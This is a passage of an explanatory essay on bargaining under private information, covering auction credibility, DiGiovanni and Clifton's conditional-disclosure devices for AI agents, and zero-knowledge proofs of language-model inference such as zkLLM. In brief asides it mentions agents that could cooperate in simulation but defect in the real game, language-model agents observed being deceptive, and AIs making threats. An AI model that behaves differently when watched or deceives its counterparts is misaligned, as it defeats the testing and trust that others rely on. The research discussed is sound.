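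Secure computation only replaces such a mediator, so it can produce only deals that a perfectly discreet mediator could. The argument depends on a party with one value being able to imitate a party with any other. A proof that the stated value is true would prevent this, but it would need evidence from outside the protocol.

### What two bargainers lose

The size of the loss depends on the bargaining rule and on what the parties believe. In *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983), Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed the rule from the patent for electronic negotiation, but did not assume that the parties enter their true limits. Under this rule, both parties submit a sealed price and trade at the average if the prices are compatible.

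Suppose again that both values are equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Call the seller's value *s* and the buyer's *b*. In equilibrium,

seller's price = (2/3)*s* + 1/4

buyer's price = (2/3)*b* + 1/12.

To see why, take the seller's formula as given. Its prices are then spread evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. A buyer that is about to offer *p* can consider offering a tiny amount more. The increase wins over sellers whose price is just above *p*, and each of those deals is worth *b* − *p* to the buyer. But the buyer also pays half of the increase to every seller whose price lies between 1/4 and *p*, and those sellers would have sold anyway. The two effects balance when

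*b* − *p* = (*p* − 1/4)/2,

which gives *p* = (2/3)*b* + 1/12. The same reasoning from the other side gives the seller's formula.

Under the two formulas, the parties trade only if *b* − *s* is at least 1/4. If the seller's value is 0.5 and the buyer's is 0.7, the seller asks for 0.58, the buyer offers 0.55, and they miss a deal worth 0.2. The trade in the running example also fails if prices form a continuous scale from 0 to 63, because the seller with a floor of 37 asks for about 40.4 and the buyer with a ceiling of 52 offers about 39.9.

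The expected loss follows from the gap between the two values, *d* = *b* − *s*. For gaps between 0 and 1, the probability density is 1 − *d*, since large gaps are rarer than small ones. If the parties made every worthwhile deal, the expected gain would be

∫₀¹ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d* = 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.

If the parties make deals only when the gap is 1/4 or more, the integral runs from 1/4 to 1 and comes to 9/64, about 84% of 1/6. They miss 44% of the worthwhile deals, but those are the deals with the smallest gains.

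Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can do better than 9/64 in this case without a subsidy. A secure computation could, however, remove the need to shade prices. It could take the parties' true values as inputs, allow a deal only if the gap is at least 1/4, and set the price at (*s* + *b*)/3 + 1/6. Parties who shaded their prices would have reached the same price, so entering true values is now each party's best choice. *Ransomware Negotiation* also builds the incentive for honesty into the function that its garbled circuit computes. Two agents that use such a function no longer need to misstate their values, but they still lose the deals with small gaps.

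### Why shading pays less in a crowd

The beet auction had far more than two traders, which made shading less attractive. A lower bid saves a buyer money only if that bid sets the price. The buyer loses the purchase if another trader's bid lies between the honest bid and the shaded one. As the number of traders grows, any one bid is less likely to set the price, and the other bids lie closer together, so even slight shading can lose the purchase.

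*The Rate of Convergence to Efficiency in the Buyer's Bid Double Auction* (Satterthwaite and Williams, 1989) gives an example with *m* buyers and *m* sellers, each trading one item, and values spread evenly from 0 to 1. Sellers bid honestly because their own bids never affect the price they receive under the paper's auction rule. Only buyers bid below their true values, each bidding *m*/(*m* + 1) of that value.

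| Traders on each side | Buyer's bid as a share of its value | Share of possible gains lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 25% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 4/5 | 1.7% |
| 8 | 8/9 | 0.4% |
| 12 | 12/13 | 0.2% |

Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams (1994), in *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information*, extended the result to auctions in which both buyers and sellers can influence the price. The amount by which traders misstate their values shrinks at least as fast as 1/*m*, and the resulting loss at least as fast as 1/*m*². Doubling the number of traders roughly halves the misstatement and cuts the loss to about a quarter.

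With 1,229 bidders, a Danish farmer had little to gain by shading bids. The models do not fit the auction exactly, because each farmer traded many tons, and a large farm could have moved the price by holding back part of what it wanted to sell or buy. But it would still have had much less influence than either side has in a two-party negotiation. AI agents that trade something interchangeable, such as computing time, could use a market like this, but two agents bargaining over a particular contract have no other bidders to limit what they can gain by shading.

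### When the auctioneer cheats

The auctioneer can lie as well as the bidders. In many auctions the seller runs the auction and is the only one who sees all the bids. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidders can safely enter their true values, because a winner's own bid does not set the price. But if the bids are 5 and 10, the winner should pay 5, and the auctioneer can charge 9 by claiming that somebody else bid 9, without the winner being able to tell.

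The economists Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if the auctioneer cannot gain by cheating in ways that no bidder could detect. They showed that an auction that maximizes the seller's revenue cannot be credible, give bidders a reason to be honest and finish in one round all at the same time, as Ferreira and Weinberg (2020) explain in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*.

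A second-price auction with a minimum price is honest and quick but not credible. A first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid, is quick and credible, but bidders offer less than the item is worth to them. An auction in which the price climbs until one bidder is left is honest and credible but can take many rounds. Online advertising auctions have to finish in milliseconds, before a page loads, and major advertising exchanges switched from second-price to first-price auctions because their customers wanted to be able to trust the result. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) points out that suspicion alone can also do harm, since bidders may stay away from an auction they think is rigged.

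Commitments offer a way around this result. In the first round of Ferreira and Weinberg's auction, every bidder sends the auctioneer a commitment to its bid, and the auctioneer forwards all the commitments to all the bidders. In the second round, the bidders open their commitments, and the auctioneer forwards the opened bids. The auctioneer can therefore no longer invent a bid of 9 after seeing the bid of 10.

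The auctioneer can still cheat by entering fake bidders before the first round closes, with commitments to 6, 7, 8, 9, 11 and 12. Once it sees that the highest real bid is 10, it opens the fakes up to 9 and leaves 11 and 12 sealed, as if those bidders had lost their connection. The winner again pays 9. Ferreira and Weinberg therefore add a fine for every commitment that stays sealed, paid to the winner. The auctioneer does not know in advance where the real bids will fall, so it would need many fakes and would risk many fines.

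A large enough fine exists if very high values are rare enough among bidders, meaning that the chance of a value lying just above *x*, given that it is at least *x*, never falls as *x* rises. The uniform distribution meets this condition. When very high values are somewhat more common, a fine can reduce the auctioneer's profit from cheating to almost nothing, but not always to zero. For some distributions with still more high values, no fine works, even with a single bidder.

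This auction gives up the privacy that the Danish farmers wanted, because all the bidders see the opened bids. It also doesn't prevent every kind of cheating. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) considers a seller who secretly offers one bidder a side deal that benefits both of them, and shows that a first-price auction may not withstand this even with public announcements. *Very Credible Auction* (2026) describes a simpler trick, in which the seller tells the winner after a first-price auction that the price has gone up. A winner who values the item at more than the new price will still pay, unless it can commit to refusing.

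### Private protocols for AI agents

Researchers have begun to design such protocols for software agents. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) proposes a format for sealed-bid auctions as an extension to A2A, a standard for messages between AI agents. Each bid comes with a hash that commits the bidder to it and prevents an agent from lowering its bid late in the auction. Only the auctioneer sees the bids before the close, so the auctioneer could still make up a bid unless the bidders also receive one another's commitments, as they do in Ferreira and Weinberg's auction.

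A paper in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) deals with agents that negotiate over several linked issues at once. An earlier protocol searched for a good agreement step by step but showed the agents every candidate, so they could infer each other's preferences. The new protocol runs the whole search under secure computation, and its designers tested it with up to 17 agents.

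In *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations*, Roy and Singh (2026) measured how long the cryptography takes. Their agents run on the user's own device and bargain over insurance and business purchases. First, each agent's processor certifies which program it is running, which takes 45 milliseconds. The agents then use secure two-party computation to check whether their price ranges overlap, which takes 120 milliseconds. Each later offer carries a zero-knowledge proof that the price is within the sender's limits, and each proof takes 80 milliseconds to make. When two offers are close enough, the agents settle on their average. On high-end devices, negotiations took between 380 and 740 milliseconds on average, depending on their complexity.

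Without the overlap check, the success rate fell by 8%. Roy and Singh attribute this to agents entering negotiations in which no deal was possible, so the figure reflects the effort the check saves more than any additional deals. They also acknowledge that an agent's pattern of concessions can reveal its limit, regardless of what the proofs hide.

The overlap check uses whatever limits the user or the agent declares, whether or not they are true. If a seller with a floor of 37 declares 45 and the buyer's ceiling is 42, the check will find no possible deal, and the two agents will miss a trade that would have gained them 5 in total.

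## DiGiovanni and Clifton's model of conditional disclosure

If a seller could prove the lowest price it would accept, whenever it liked and at no cost, it might have little choice but to do so, because a buyer would take silence as a sign that this price is low.

### How silence gives a secret away

Suppose both sides know that the buyer's ceiling is 52, and the buyer thinks the seller's floor is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 52. They have agreed to trade midway between 52 and the buyer's best estimate of the floor. If no seller proved anything, the estimate would be 26 and the price 39. Any seller with a floor above 26 can therefore raise the price by proving it. A seller with a floor of 37, for example, would raise it to 44.5. A buyer who understands this will conclude that a seller who proves nothing has a floor of 26 or less, and will lower its estimate to 13. Sellers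 with floors from 14 to 26 now gain by proving theirs, which lowers the estimate for the rest to 6.5. The same reasoning repeats until only a seller with a floor of 0 has no reason to prove its floor.

Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the classic argument in 1981, and *Coalition-Proof Disclosure* (2026) summarises it as "skepticism toward silence forces full revelation". The same argument applies to vague proofs. If a seller proves only that the floor is at least 30, a sceptical buyer will ask why the seller did not prove 31, and will treat the floor as exactly 30.

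Unravelling depends on the seller gaining from the proof, and a seller facing a single final offer gains nothing by proving the exact lowest price it would accept. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies games in which one side discloses evidence and the other then proposes the terms. It shows that these games can have many equilibria, and that voluntary disclosure can produce any pair of payoffs that an outside designer could achieve by controlling what the proposer learns.

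Disclosure costs can stop unravelling partway. If a proof costs the seller 2 in the midpoint example, sellers with floors from 0 to 8 can all stay silent. The buyer then estimates their floor at 4 and pays 28. A seller who proved a floor of 8 could raise the price to 30, but the increase would only cover the cost of the proof. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that full unravelling requires disclosure to be worth its cost for practically every type of firm, and that an equilibrium with some silent firms can exist even then. Silence is also weaker evidence of a low floor if the buyer thinks an honest seller might have no proof to show.

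### A strength that comes with a weakness

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) consider a different obstacle, where the disclosure that would prevent a war also exposes a weakness. Both were at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation in London.

In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, country 1 offers country 2 a share of a disputed territory, and country 2 either accepts or goes to war. Country 1 does not know whether country 2's army is strong or weak. The paper uses variables, but in this illustration the territory is worth 1, war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and country 2 wins with probability 0.6 if strong and 0.3 if weak. The expected payoff from war is then 0.5 for a strong country 2 and 0.2 for a weak one.

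Country 1 can offer 0.5, which country 2 will accept either way, or 0.2, which only a weak country 2 will accept. The low offer is better for country 1 if the chance that country 2 is strong is below

(*p*<sub>S</sub> − *p*<sub>W</sub>)/(*p*<sub>S</sub> − *p*<sub>W</sub> + *c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>) = 0.3/0.5 = 60%,

where *p*<sub>S</sub> and *p*<sub>W</sub> are the chances of winning for a strong and a weak country 2, and *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are the costs of war. If country 1 puts the chance at 40%, it offers 0.2, and a strong country 2 fights. Country 1 ends up with 0.3 on average and country 2 with 0.5, so the war has destroyed 0.2.

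A strong country 2 could invite inspectors to measure its army, but they would also see which of two places contains its weak point. Country 1 will not attack the weak point without knowing where it is, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. After an inspection, it would offer 0.5 and then attack the weak point anyway. If the attack reduces country 2's payoff by 0.15, country 2 is left with 0.35, which is less than it gets from war, so it refuses the inspection. Refusing therefore no longer shows that a country is weak, because strong countries also have a reason to refuse.

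AI agents could face the same difficulty. In an earlier workshop version, *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) point out that to disclose something, an agent may have to share all of a neural network's parameters, which could expose information that others can exploit.

### Disclosure on agreed terms

Their solution is conditional disclosure. Country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has bound itself not to exploit the weak point and to give country 2 a share equal to its chance of winning. A strong country 2 then gets 0.6 instead of 0.5, and country 1 keeps 0.4 instead of 0.3.

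The general model starts from any game in which each player has a type, meaning everything it privately knows. After learning their types, the players simultaneously submit devices that will act for them. Each device has a response rule, which chooses an action, and a disclosure rule, which decides which other players will learn the owner's type. Both rules can depend on which devices the others have submitted. The response rule can also use the types that others disclose and a random signal that everyone trusts. In the model, a player can withhold its type but cannot fake it.

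An earlier model by Françoise Forges (2013) had response rules but no verified disclosure. Players in that model could reach only agreements under which no player gains by misreporting their type. The agreement between the two countries does not meet this condition, because a weak country 2 would claim to be strong and get 0.6 instead of 0.3.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove what game theorists call a folk theorem, a result that identifies all the payoffs that self-interested players can sustain in equilibrium. With conditional disclosure, these are exactly the payoffs that meet two conditions. They must be feasible, meaning that some joint plan based on the players' true types would produce them. They must also be interim individually rational, meaning that each player, knowing only its own type, expects at least as much as it could get if the others did their best to punish it. For player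 1 in a two-player game, this second condition is

*x*<sub>1</sub>(*t*<sub>1</sub>) ≥ max<sub>*a*</sub> E[*u*<sub>1</sub>(*t*<sub>1</sub>, *t*<sub>2</sub>, *a*, *τ*(*t*<sub>2</sub>))] for every type *t*<sub>1</sub>.

Here *x*<sub>1</sub> is player 1's expected payoff from the agreement, *u*<sub>1</sub> is its payoff in the game, *a* is the action it takes if it breaks the agreement, and *τ* is player 2's plan for punishing it. E is the average over the types that player 2 might have. The same plan *τ* has to work against every type of player 1, because a player that breaks the agreement may not have disclosed its type.

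The proof gives every player a device that discloses the player's type to each player who submitted the expected device. If everyone submits the expected device, all the types are known, and the devices carry out the agreement, which can depend on those types. If one player submits something else, the others' devices share types with each other, withhold them from the deviator and punish it. By the second condition, the deviator does no better than it would have by complying. The reasoning isn't circular, because each device checks only which devices the others submitted, not what those devices will do.

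The players can therefore always sustain some efficient outcome, meaning one where nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off. In the running example, the seller's device would reveal the floor of 37 only to a buyer's device already bound to pay the midpoint, so the two would trade at 44.5. A buyer who learned the floor without being bound in this way could offer 37. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem does not rule out the efficient outcome, because a seller that must disclose truthfully cannot pretend to have a higher floor.

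### Programs that simulate each other

The devices in the proof recognise only one another, so they punish a device that would behave identically but is worded slightly differently. The same problem affects a 2004 construction by Moshe Tennenholtz for the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. His program reads the other player's source code, cooperates if that code matches its own, and otherwise defects.

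Caspar Oesterheld (2019) found a more flexible program. With a small probability *ε* it cooperates. Otherwise it simulates the other program and does whatever that program would do against it. The other program may simulate it in turn, and so on. Eventually one of the simulated programs hits the probability-*ε* case and cooperates. The program simulating it then cooperates too, and so does every program further up the chain.

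DiGiovanni and Clifton extend this program to games where players have private information, called their type. Their program first checks whether every other program would disclose its type, and punishes if any would not. If all would, it checks whether they would also carry out the agreement, and if they would, it carries out the agreement too. It discloses its own type to another program only if that program discloses in return and either keeps to the agreement or helps punish a player that does not.

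The number of simulations can grow exponentially with depth, so the programs would almost never all stop if each made its own random draw. Instead, all simulations at the same depth share one draw. The programs are not given their depth, because a program that could detect it was in a simulation could cooperate there and defect in the real game.

If everyone uses the program, they carry out the agreement with certainty. A player that switches to another program can escape punishment only if one of the first two draws is below *ε*. DiGiovanni and Clifton show that it can therefore expect to gain at most

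*δ* = *ū*((1 − *ε*)<sup>−2</sup> − 1),

where *ū* is the largest payoff anyone can get in the game. This makes the set of programs a *δ*-Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which no player, given what it knows, expects to gain more than *δ* by switching. With *ε* at 1%, *δ* is about 2% of *ū*. A smaller *ε* leaves less to exploit but makes the simulations longer. They end once two successive draws are below *ε*, which at 1% takes about 10,100 levels on average.

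The program also assumes that an agent runs the code it shows. Anyone who can read that code might find the agent's secret before the agent has agreed to disclose anything. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping private information in a separate module, or letting copies of the agents inspect each other inside a secure box. The copies would report only what the devices permit, and the box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out more.

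How to build such a program with neural networks is an open question, and agents from different developers may be unable to read each other's commitments. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that revealing a model's source code may be impractical. Open code also does not guarantee good behaviour. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites experiments in which language-model agents playing open-source games were sometimes cooperative and sometimes deceptive.

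### Proving the strength and hiding the weak point

In the workshop version, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that country 2 would not need a conditional device if it could reveal its strength without revealing its weak point. Unravelling would lead it to reveal its strength, and country 1 does not need to know the weak point to make an acceptable offer.

Zero-knowledge proofs could be used to do this, although DiGiovanni and Clifton do not propose them. Country 2 could commit to its military data and prove the predicate "our chance of winning is at least 0.6", if both sides accept the formula for that chance and have evidence that the data are true. An AI agent could prove a test score in the same way. The proof would cover a computation over all the weights but reveal only the result, so the network would not need separate modules for its abilities and its weaknesses.

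If a strong country 2 with no weak point used this kind of proof to show its strength, country 1 would offer 0.5 under the example's rules, exactly what country 2 expects from war. Country 1 would keep all of the 0.2 saved by avoiding war, so even a slight disadvantage to making the proof would deter country 2. The workshop version nonetheless says that such a country would prefer to prove its strength. A conditional device can reserve part of the gain for country 2.

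Zero-knowledge proofs might help with that too. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) shows how a party can commit to a set of rules without revealing them, prove that the rules give others the right incentives, and later prove that it followed them, all without a mediator. By extension, country 1 could prove that its hidden bargaining program gives 0.6 to any opponent that proves it is strong, and country 2 could wait for that proof before proving that it is strong.

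A player that can disclose exactly as much as it likes may still stay silent. The appendix to the workshop paper describes a village along the left and bottom edges of a square map of a mountain, with sides 1 unit long. The village's warriors are camped somewhere on the map, and an attacker considers every position equally likely. A camp's height is its distance from the nearer of those two edges, and warriors in higher camps are stronger. If there is a battle, the attacker wants its paratroopers to land close to the camp, while the village wants them to land as high up as possible, far from its homes.

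In the seller's case, unravelling continued because the average floor of a silent group was always below the highest floor in it. But the average of several positions on a map can be higher than all of them. Camps at (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) both have a height of 0.1, but their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), has a height of 0.5. An attacker that knows only that the camp is low will aim for the average of all the low positions, which is at least as high as any of them, so villages with low camps prefer to stay silent. Only villages with camps above a height of (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.38, reveal them.

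The attacker does not know how strong a silent village is, so it may offer too little and end up in a battle. If each side loses 0.1 by fighting and the hidden camp is higher than about 0.18, some peaceful split would have left the attacker better off and the village no worse off, and conditional devices could secure that split.

*Interactive Communication in Bilateral Trade* (2021) gives a more encouraging result for a buyer and a seller who can take turns revealing verified information. Under the best protocol, they either reach an efficient outcome after finitely many rounds or keep getting closer to one the longer they talk.

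### An early proposal for proving willingness to cooperate

An early forum proposal would use cryptography to show that an agent is likely to cooperate. An agent might want to hide its code because the code shows how large a threat has to be before the agent gives in. Anyone who learned that threshold could make a threat just above it.

Under the proposal, agent A encrypts its source code with fully homomorphic encryption, which lets others run programs on the code without decrypting it. Agent B runs a program that checks whether the code is trustworthy and signs the answer. B can't read the encrypted result, so it sends the result to A. A decrypts it, checks that it contains only a yes or no and a signature, and returns it to B. B can trust the answer because A cannot forge B's signature.

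Because B chooses the program and A sees only the answer, B could secretly test whether A would give in to a certain threat, and A would decrypt the result for it. The proposal's author acknowledged this weakness in the discussion. An ordinary zero-knowledge proof avoids it because A makes the proof and knows which predicate it is proving, but someone would still have to turn "likely to cooperate" into a predicate.

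### Agreeing on which deal to make

The folk theorem shows that good agreements are possible, but not which one the players will choose. If country 2 is strong, giving it any share between 0.5 and 0.7 is at least as good as war for both sides. Suppose country 1's device is set to concede at most 0.5 and country 2's device is set to reject anything below 0.6. The countries then go to war even if each knows everything about the other's army.

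On their poster about rational conflict, DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore conclude that devices for commitment and disclosure "help, but aren't sufficient". Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, sets out a fuller taxonomy for artificial general intelligences, meaning AI systems with broadly human-level abilities or better. Rational agents may end up in a conflict that leaves all of them worse off because:

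- they have private information that they cannot or will not disclose;
- they cannot bind themselves to a peaceful agreement;
- they cannot divide the prize or draw lots for it;
- they settle on a bad equilibrium when a better one exists;
- they guess wrongly about each other's strategies and make incompatible demands;
- one of them fears that the other punishes cooperation.

Clifton argues informally that this list is complete, though he thinks it unlikely that rational agents would settle on a bad equilibrium or fear that the other side punishes cooperation. He also doubts that advanced AIs will always be able to disclose what matters. They may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect one another, and finding out how willing a very complex system is to fight may require simulations that use a lot of computing power. Partial progress could do harm, since agents that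 can make more credible commitments may also make more threats.

DiGiovanni's later *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes two AIs that bind themselves step by step to ways of bargaining while still uncertain about what the other will do. The model leaves out private information. DiGiovanni expects real AIs to have it, but does not expect it to change which interventions against conflict look most promising. His example of such an intervention is safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that are guaranteed not to leave any party worse off. He does not argue for this expectation in detail. Even if he is right, proofs could still be useful when a hidden fact is the only obstacle to a deal.

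Experiments with current agents support both views. Erdogan and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 agents with little time to negotiate reached more deals when they knew both price limits. But in markets with many buyers and sellers, full disclosure cut GPT-5.1 agents' gains from 98.9% of the maximum to 91.0%. The agents still found the right trading partners, but sellers too often asked for more than buyers would offer. In markets where trades were worth the most, full disclosure, which gave agents the facts that a proof could have given them, reduced the number of completed trades for nine of the ten models.

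## zkLLM and how a proof about a language model is built

To prove a fact about an AI agent without handing over its weights, the owner usually has to prove something about a computation that uses all of them. The basic case is a proof of inference, which shows that a given output came from running committed weights on a given input. Researchers call this field zero-knowledge machine learning, or zkML.

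In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) describe what they believe was the first zero-knowledge proof system designed for large language models. In their example, a regulator sends prompts to a company's model to check whether it produces illegal output. The regulator wants to be sure that the answers come from the real model, and the company wants to keep its weights secret. Ordinary users have a similar problem. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that they cannot check whether a routing service has secretly passed their question to a different model to save money.

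A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. These lists pass through a series of layers, which multiply them by tables of weights, called matrices, and apply a few other functions between the multiplications. The model then scores every possible next token. In zkLLM, the model's structure, the prompt and the output are public, while the weights and all the numbers calculated along the way stay hidden.

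### Committing to the weights

The owner first publishes a commitment to the weights and can reuse it for every later proof. A plain hash, like the one that fixed the seller's floor, would be awkward because each proof would have to include the hashing of billions of weights. Sun and colleagues use commitments that allow hidden values to be added. Anyone who holds commitments to two weights can combine them into a commitment to, say, twice the first plus three times the second, without learning either weight. One commitment can also cover a row of weights, so a table of a million weights needs only about a thousand commitments.

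*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same type of commitment to prove how well a model scores on an auditor's texts. Each row's commitment must include a random number, as the seller's did, so that an auditor cannot test guesses about the row.

### Turning decimals into whole numbers

Models normally compute with decimals, which computers store in a rounded form called floating point. The proofs work with whole numbers in a finite field, which here means keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed prime, such as 101 in the sugar-beet example.

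The prover multiplies every decimal by a fixed scale and rounds the result, a step called quantisation. With a scale of 10, 0.5 becomes 5 and 0.3 becomes 3. Negative numbers wrap around, so −0.3 becomes −3, which is 98 if the prime is 101. Multiplying two scaled numbers also multiplies their scales, so 5 × 3 = 15 stands for 0.15 at a scale of 100. To return to a scale of 10, the prover divides 15 by 10 and rounds the result to 2, which stands for 0.2. The proof has to cover every such rounding.

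The prime must be large enough that no calculation can wrap around unnoticed. For example, a check that uses remainders after division by 101 would accept 19 when the true sum is 120. zkLLM uses a prime of about 255 binary digits, which leaves plenty of room, but computers handle smaller numbers faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of only 31 binary digits and limits every intermediate result so that both sides of each equation stay below the prime.

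### Freivalds' check

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication. In the 1970s, the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check a matrix product without recomputing it. Suppose the prover claims that *AB* = *C*, where *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and *C* has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The verifier picks a random list of two numbers, *r*, say (2, 3), and calculates

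*Br* = (5 × 2 + 6 × 3, 7 × 2 + 8 × 3) = (28, 38)

*A*(*Br*) = (1 × 28 + 2 × 38, 3 × 28 + 4 × 38) = (104, 236)

*Cr* = (19 × 2 + 22 × 3, 43 × 2 + 50 × 3) = (104, 236).

The last two results match, so the check passes. If the prover had written 51 instead of 50 in *C*, the final number would have been 239 and the check would have failed.

A wrong *C* passes only if the errors cancel out. In this example, the verifier multiplies the wrong entry by the second number in *r*, so it would miss the error only if that number were 0. If the same row had other errors too, at most one value of that number would make them cancel, whatever the rest of *r* is. If the verifier picks the numbers in *r* at random from a field of *p* values, it misses an error with probability at most 1/*p*. This is about 1% when *p* is 101, and less than 1 in 10<sup>76</sup> in zkLLM's field.

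For matrices this small, the check takes 12 multiplications, more than the 8 needed to compute the product. But the ordinary method of multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes *n*³ multiplications, while the check takes 3*n*². When *n* is 4,096, that is about 69 billion multiplications for the product and 50 million for the check.

The verifier must choose *r* after the prover has fixed *C*. A prover who knew that *r* would be (2, 3) could change the second row of *C* from (43, 50) to (46, 48), which also gives 236.

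Freivalds' check alone does not work for a secret model, because the verifier needs to see *B*, which would contain the weights. The verifier would also have to process every entry of the matrices.

### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund and three colleagues published in 1992, reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about a single point. Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of this kind. Suppose a layer has the inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and multiplies them by the weights 2, 5, 1 and 4. The output is

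1 × 2 + 2 × 5 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 4 = 31.

Number the four positions 00, 01, 10 and 11 in binary, and call the two digits *a* and *b*. The formula 1 + 2*a* + *b* then gives the input at each position, and 2 − *a* + 3*b* gives the weight. (Every list of four numbers has such a formula, although some also need a term in *ab*.) The prover claims that

*g*(*a*, *b*) = (1 + 2*a* + *b*)(2 − *a* + 3*b*)

adds up to 31 over the four positions. The formulas also have values at points that are not positions in the list, such as *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, and the protocol uses these to test the claim.

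1. The prover adds *g*(*a*, 0) and *g*(*a*, 1), leaving *a* open, and sends the result, 12 + 11*a* − 4*a*².
2. The verifier tries *a* = 0 and *a* = 1 and gets 12 and 19, which add up to 31 as claimed. It then picks a random value for *a*, say 2, at which the expression equals 18. The prover now has to show that *g*(2, 0) + *g*(2, 1) = 18.
3. The prover sends *g*(2, *b*), which is 15*b* + 3*b*².
4. The verifier tries *b* = 0 and *b* = 1 and gets 0 and 18, which add up to 18. It picks a random value for *b*, say 3, at which the expression equals 72.
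5. The prover states that at the point (2, 3) the input formula equals 8 and the weight formula equals 9. The verifier checks that 8 × 9 = 72.

Suppose the prover claims an output of 32. The honest expression would fail in step 2, so the prover has to send a different one, such as 12 + 12*a* − 4*a*². Two different expressions of this form agree at no more than two values of *a*. Unless the verifier picks one of those values, the prover has another false claim to defend. At *a* = 2, for example, its expression equals 20 but the true sum is 18, so it has to lie again in the next round. Eventually, it will almost certainly have to misstate the input or the weight formula at a random point.

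Each round handles one binary digit of the position, so a sum over 8 million positions takes 23 rounds. Liang and colleagues calculate that a false claim has less than a 1 in 2<sup>248</sup> chance of passing any one of their sum-checks.

A real layer has thousands of outputs for every token, but a single sum-check can cover the entire matrix product. The verifier picks a random point and asks for the value, at that point, of a formula that represents the whole table of outputs. This value is a random mixture of all the outputs, much like *Cr* in Freivalds' check. The prover does less work for this than for multiplying the matrices. Qu, Sun and colleagues reduce that work further in *zkGPT* by using the fact that quantised numbers are small and many of the entries are zeros added as padding.

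### From the output back to the prompt

At the end of the example, the prover had not yet proved that the weight formula equals 9 at (2, 3) or that the input formula equals 8.

The commitment settles the statement about the weights. The value of the weight formula at (2, 3) is a mixture of the four weights:

2 × 2 − 3 × 5 − 4 × 1 + 6 × 4 = 9.

The multipliers 2, −3, −4 and 6 depend only on the point, so the verifier can use them to combine the commitments into one commitment to the mixture. The prover then proves that this commitment contains 9.

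The inputs of one layer are the outputs of the layer before, so the statement about the inputs becomes the starting claim for the previous layer. The proof works backwards until it reaches a claim about the prompt, which the verifier can check directly because it knows the prompt. If the final output is false, the prover has to pass a false claim from layer to layer until it makes one about the prompt or the committed weights, and the verifier can catch either.

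In this simple form, the protocol is not zero-knowledge. The number 9 reveals something about the weights, and a verifier that collected enough such mixtures could solve for every weight. Liang and colleagues describe how to add random masks to the prover's expressions and keep the weights hidden when the verifier checks the commitments. Sable has no such protection, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 of its proofs would reveal enough to reconstruct every weight. Solberg therefore intends it for models whose weights are already public.

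### Lookup arguments for everything else

A language model also uses functions that are hard to build from addition and multiplication, such as the activation function ReLU, which changes negative numbers to 0 and leaves others unchanged. For these functions, the two sides agree on a public table that lists every allowed input with its output. The prover then uses a lookup argument to show that all of its hidden input-output pairs appear in the table, without revealing which rows it used.

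zkLLM's lookup argument is based on fractions. Suppose the table contains the numbers 2, 5 and 6, and the prover's hidden list is 2, 5, 2. Then

1/(*X* + 2) + 1/(*X* + 5) + 1/(*X* + 2) = 2/(*X* + 2) + 1/(*X* + 5) + 0/(*X* + 6).

The left side has one fraction for each number in the list. The right side has one for each row of the table, with a numerator equal to the number of times the prover used that row. If the list contained a number missing from the table, such as 7, the left side would include 1/(*X* + 7), and no set of counts could make the two sides equal for every *X*. The prover commits to its list and its counts, the verifier picks a random *X*, and they use a sum-check to test whether the two sides match. To look up pairs, the prover uses another random number from the verifier to merge each input and output into a single number.

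The same method proves rounding. To show that 15 divided by 10 rounds to 2, the prover writes 15 = 10 × 2 − 5 and proves that the remainder, −5, is in a table of the integers from −5 to 4. When a step combines rounding with ReLU, Sun and colleagues use one table for the remainder and another for the rounded value. If each has 65,536 rows, they total 131,072 rows, while a single table of all possible inputs would need more than 4 billion.

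zkGPT makes divisions and square roots cheaper to prove. The prover supplies the answer, which Qu and colleagues call "advice", and proves only that a number lies within a certain range. For example, to show that the square root of 50 is 7 when rounded down, it is enough to show that 50 is at least 7² and less than 8².

The fraction method can miss cheating in a small field. If the prime were 101 and the prover used the forbidden number 7 exactly 101 times, the fractions for those lookups would add up to 101/(*X* + 7). This equals 0 in that field, so the check would not detect them. Sable's prime is about 2 billion, and running a large model on 16,384 tokens takes about 700 billion lookups. Solberg therefore splits the lookups into batches smaller than the prime.

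### Why softmax takes so much of the time

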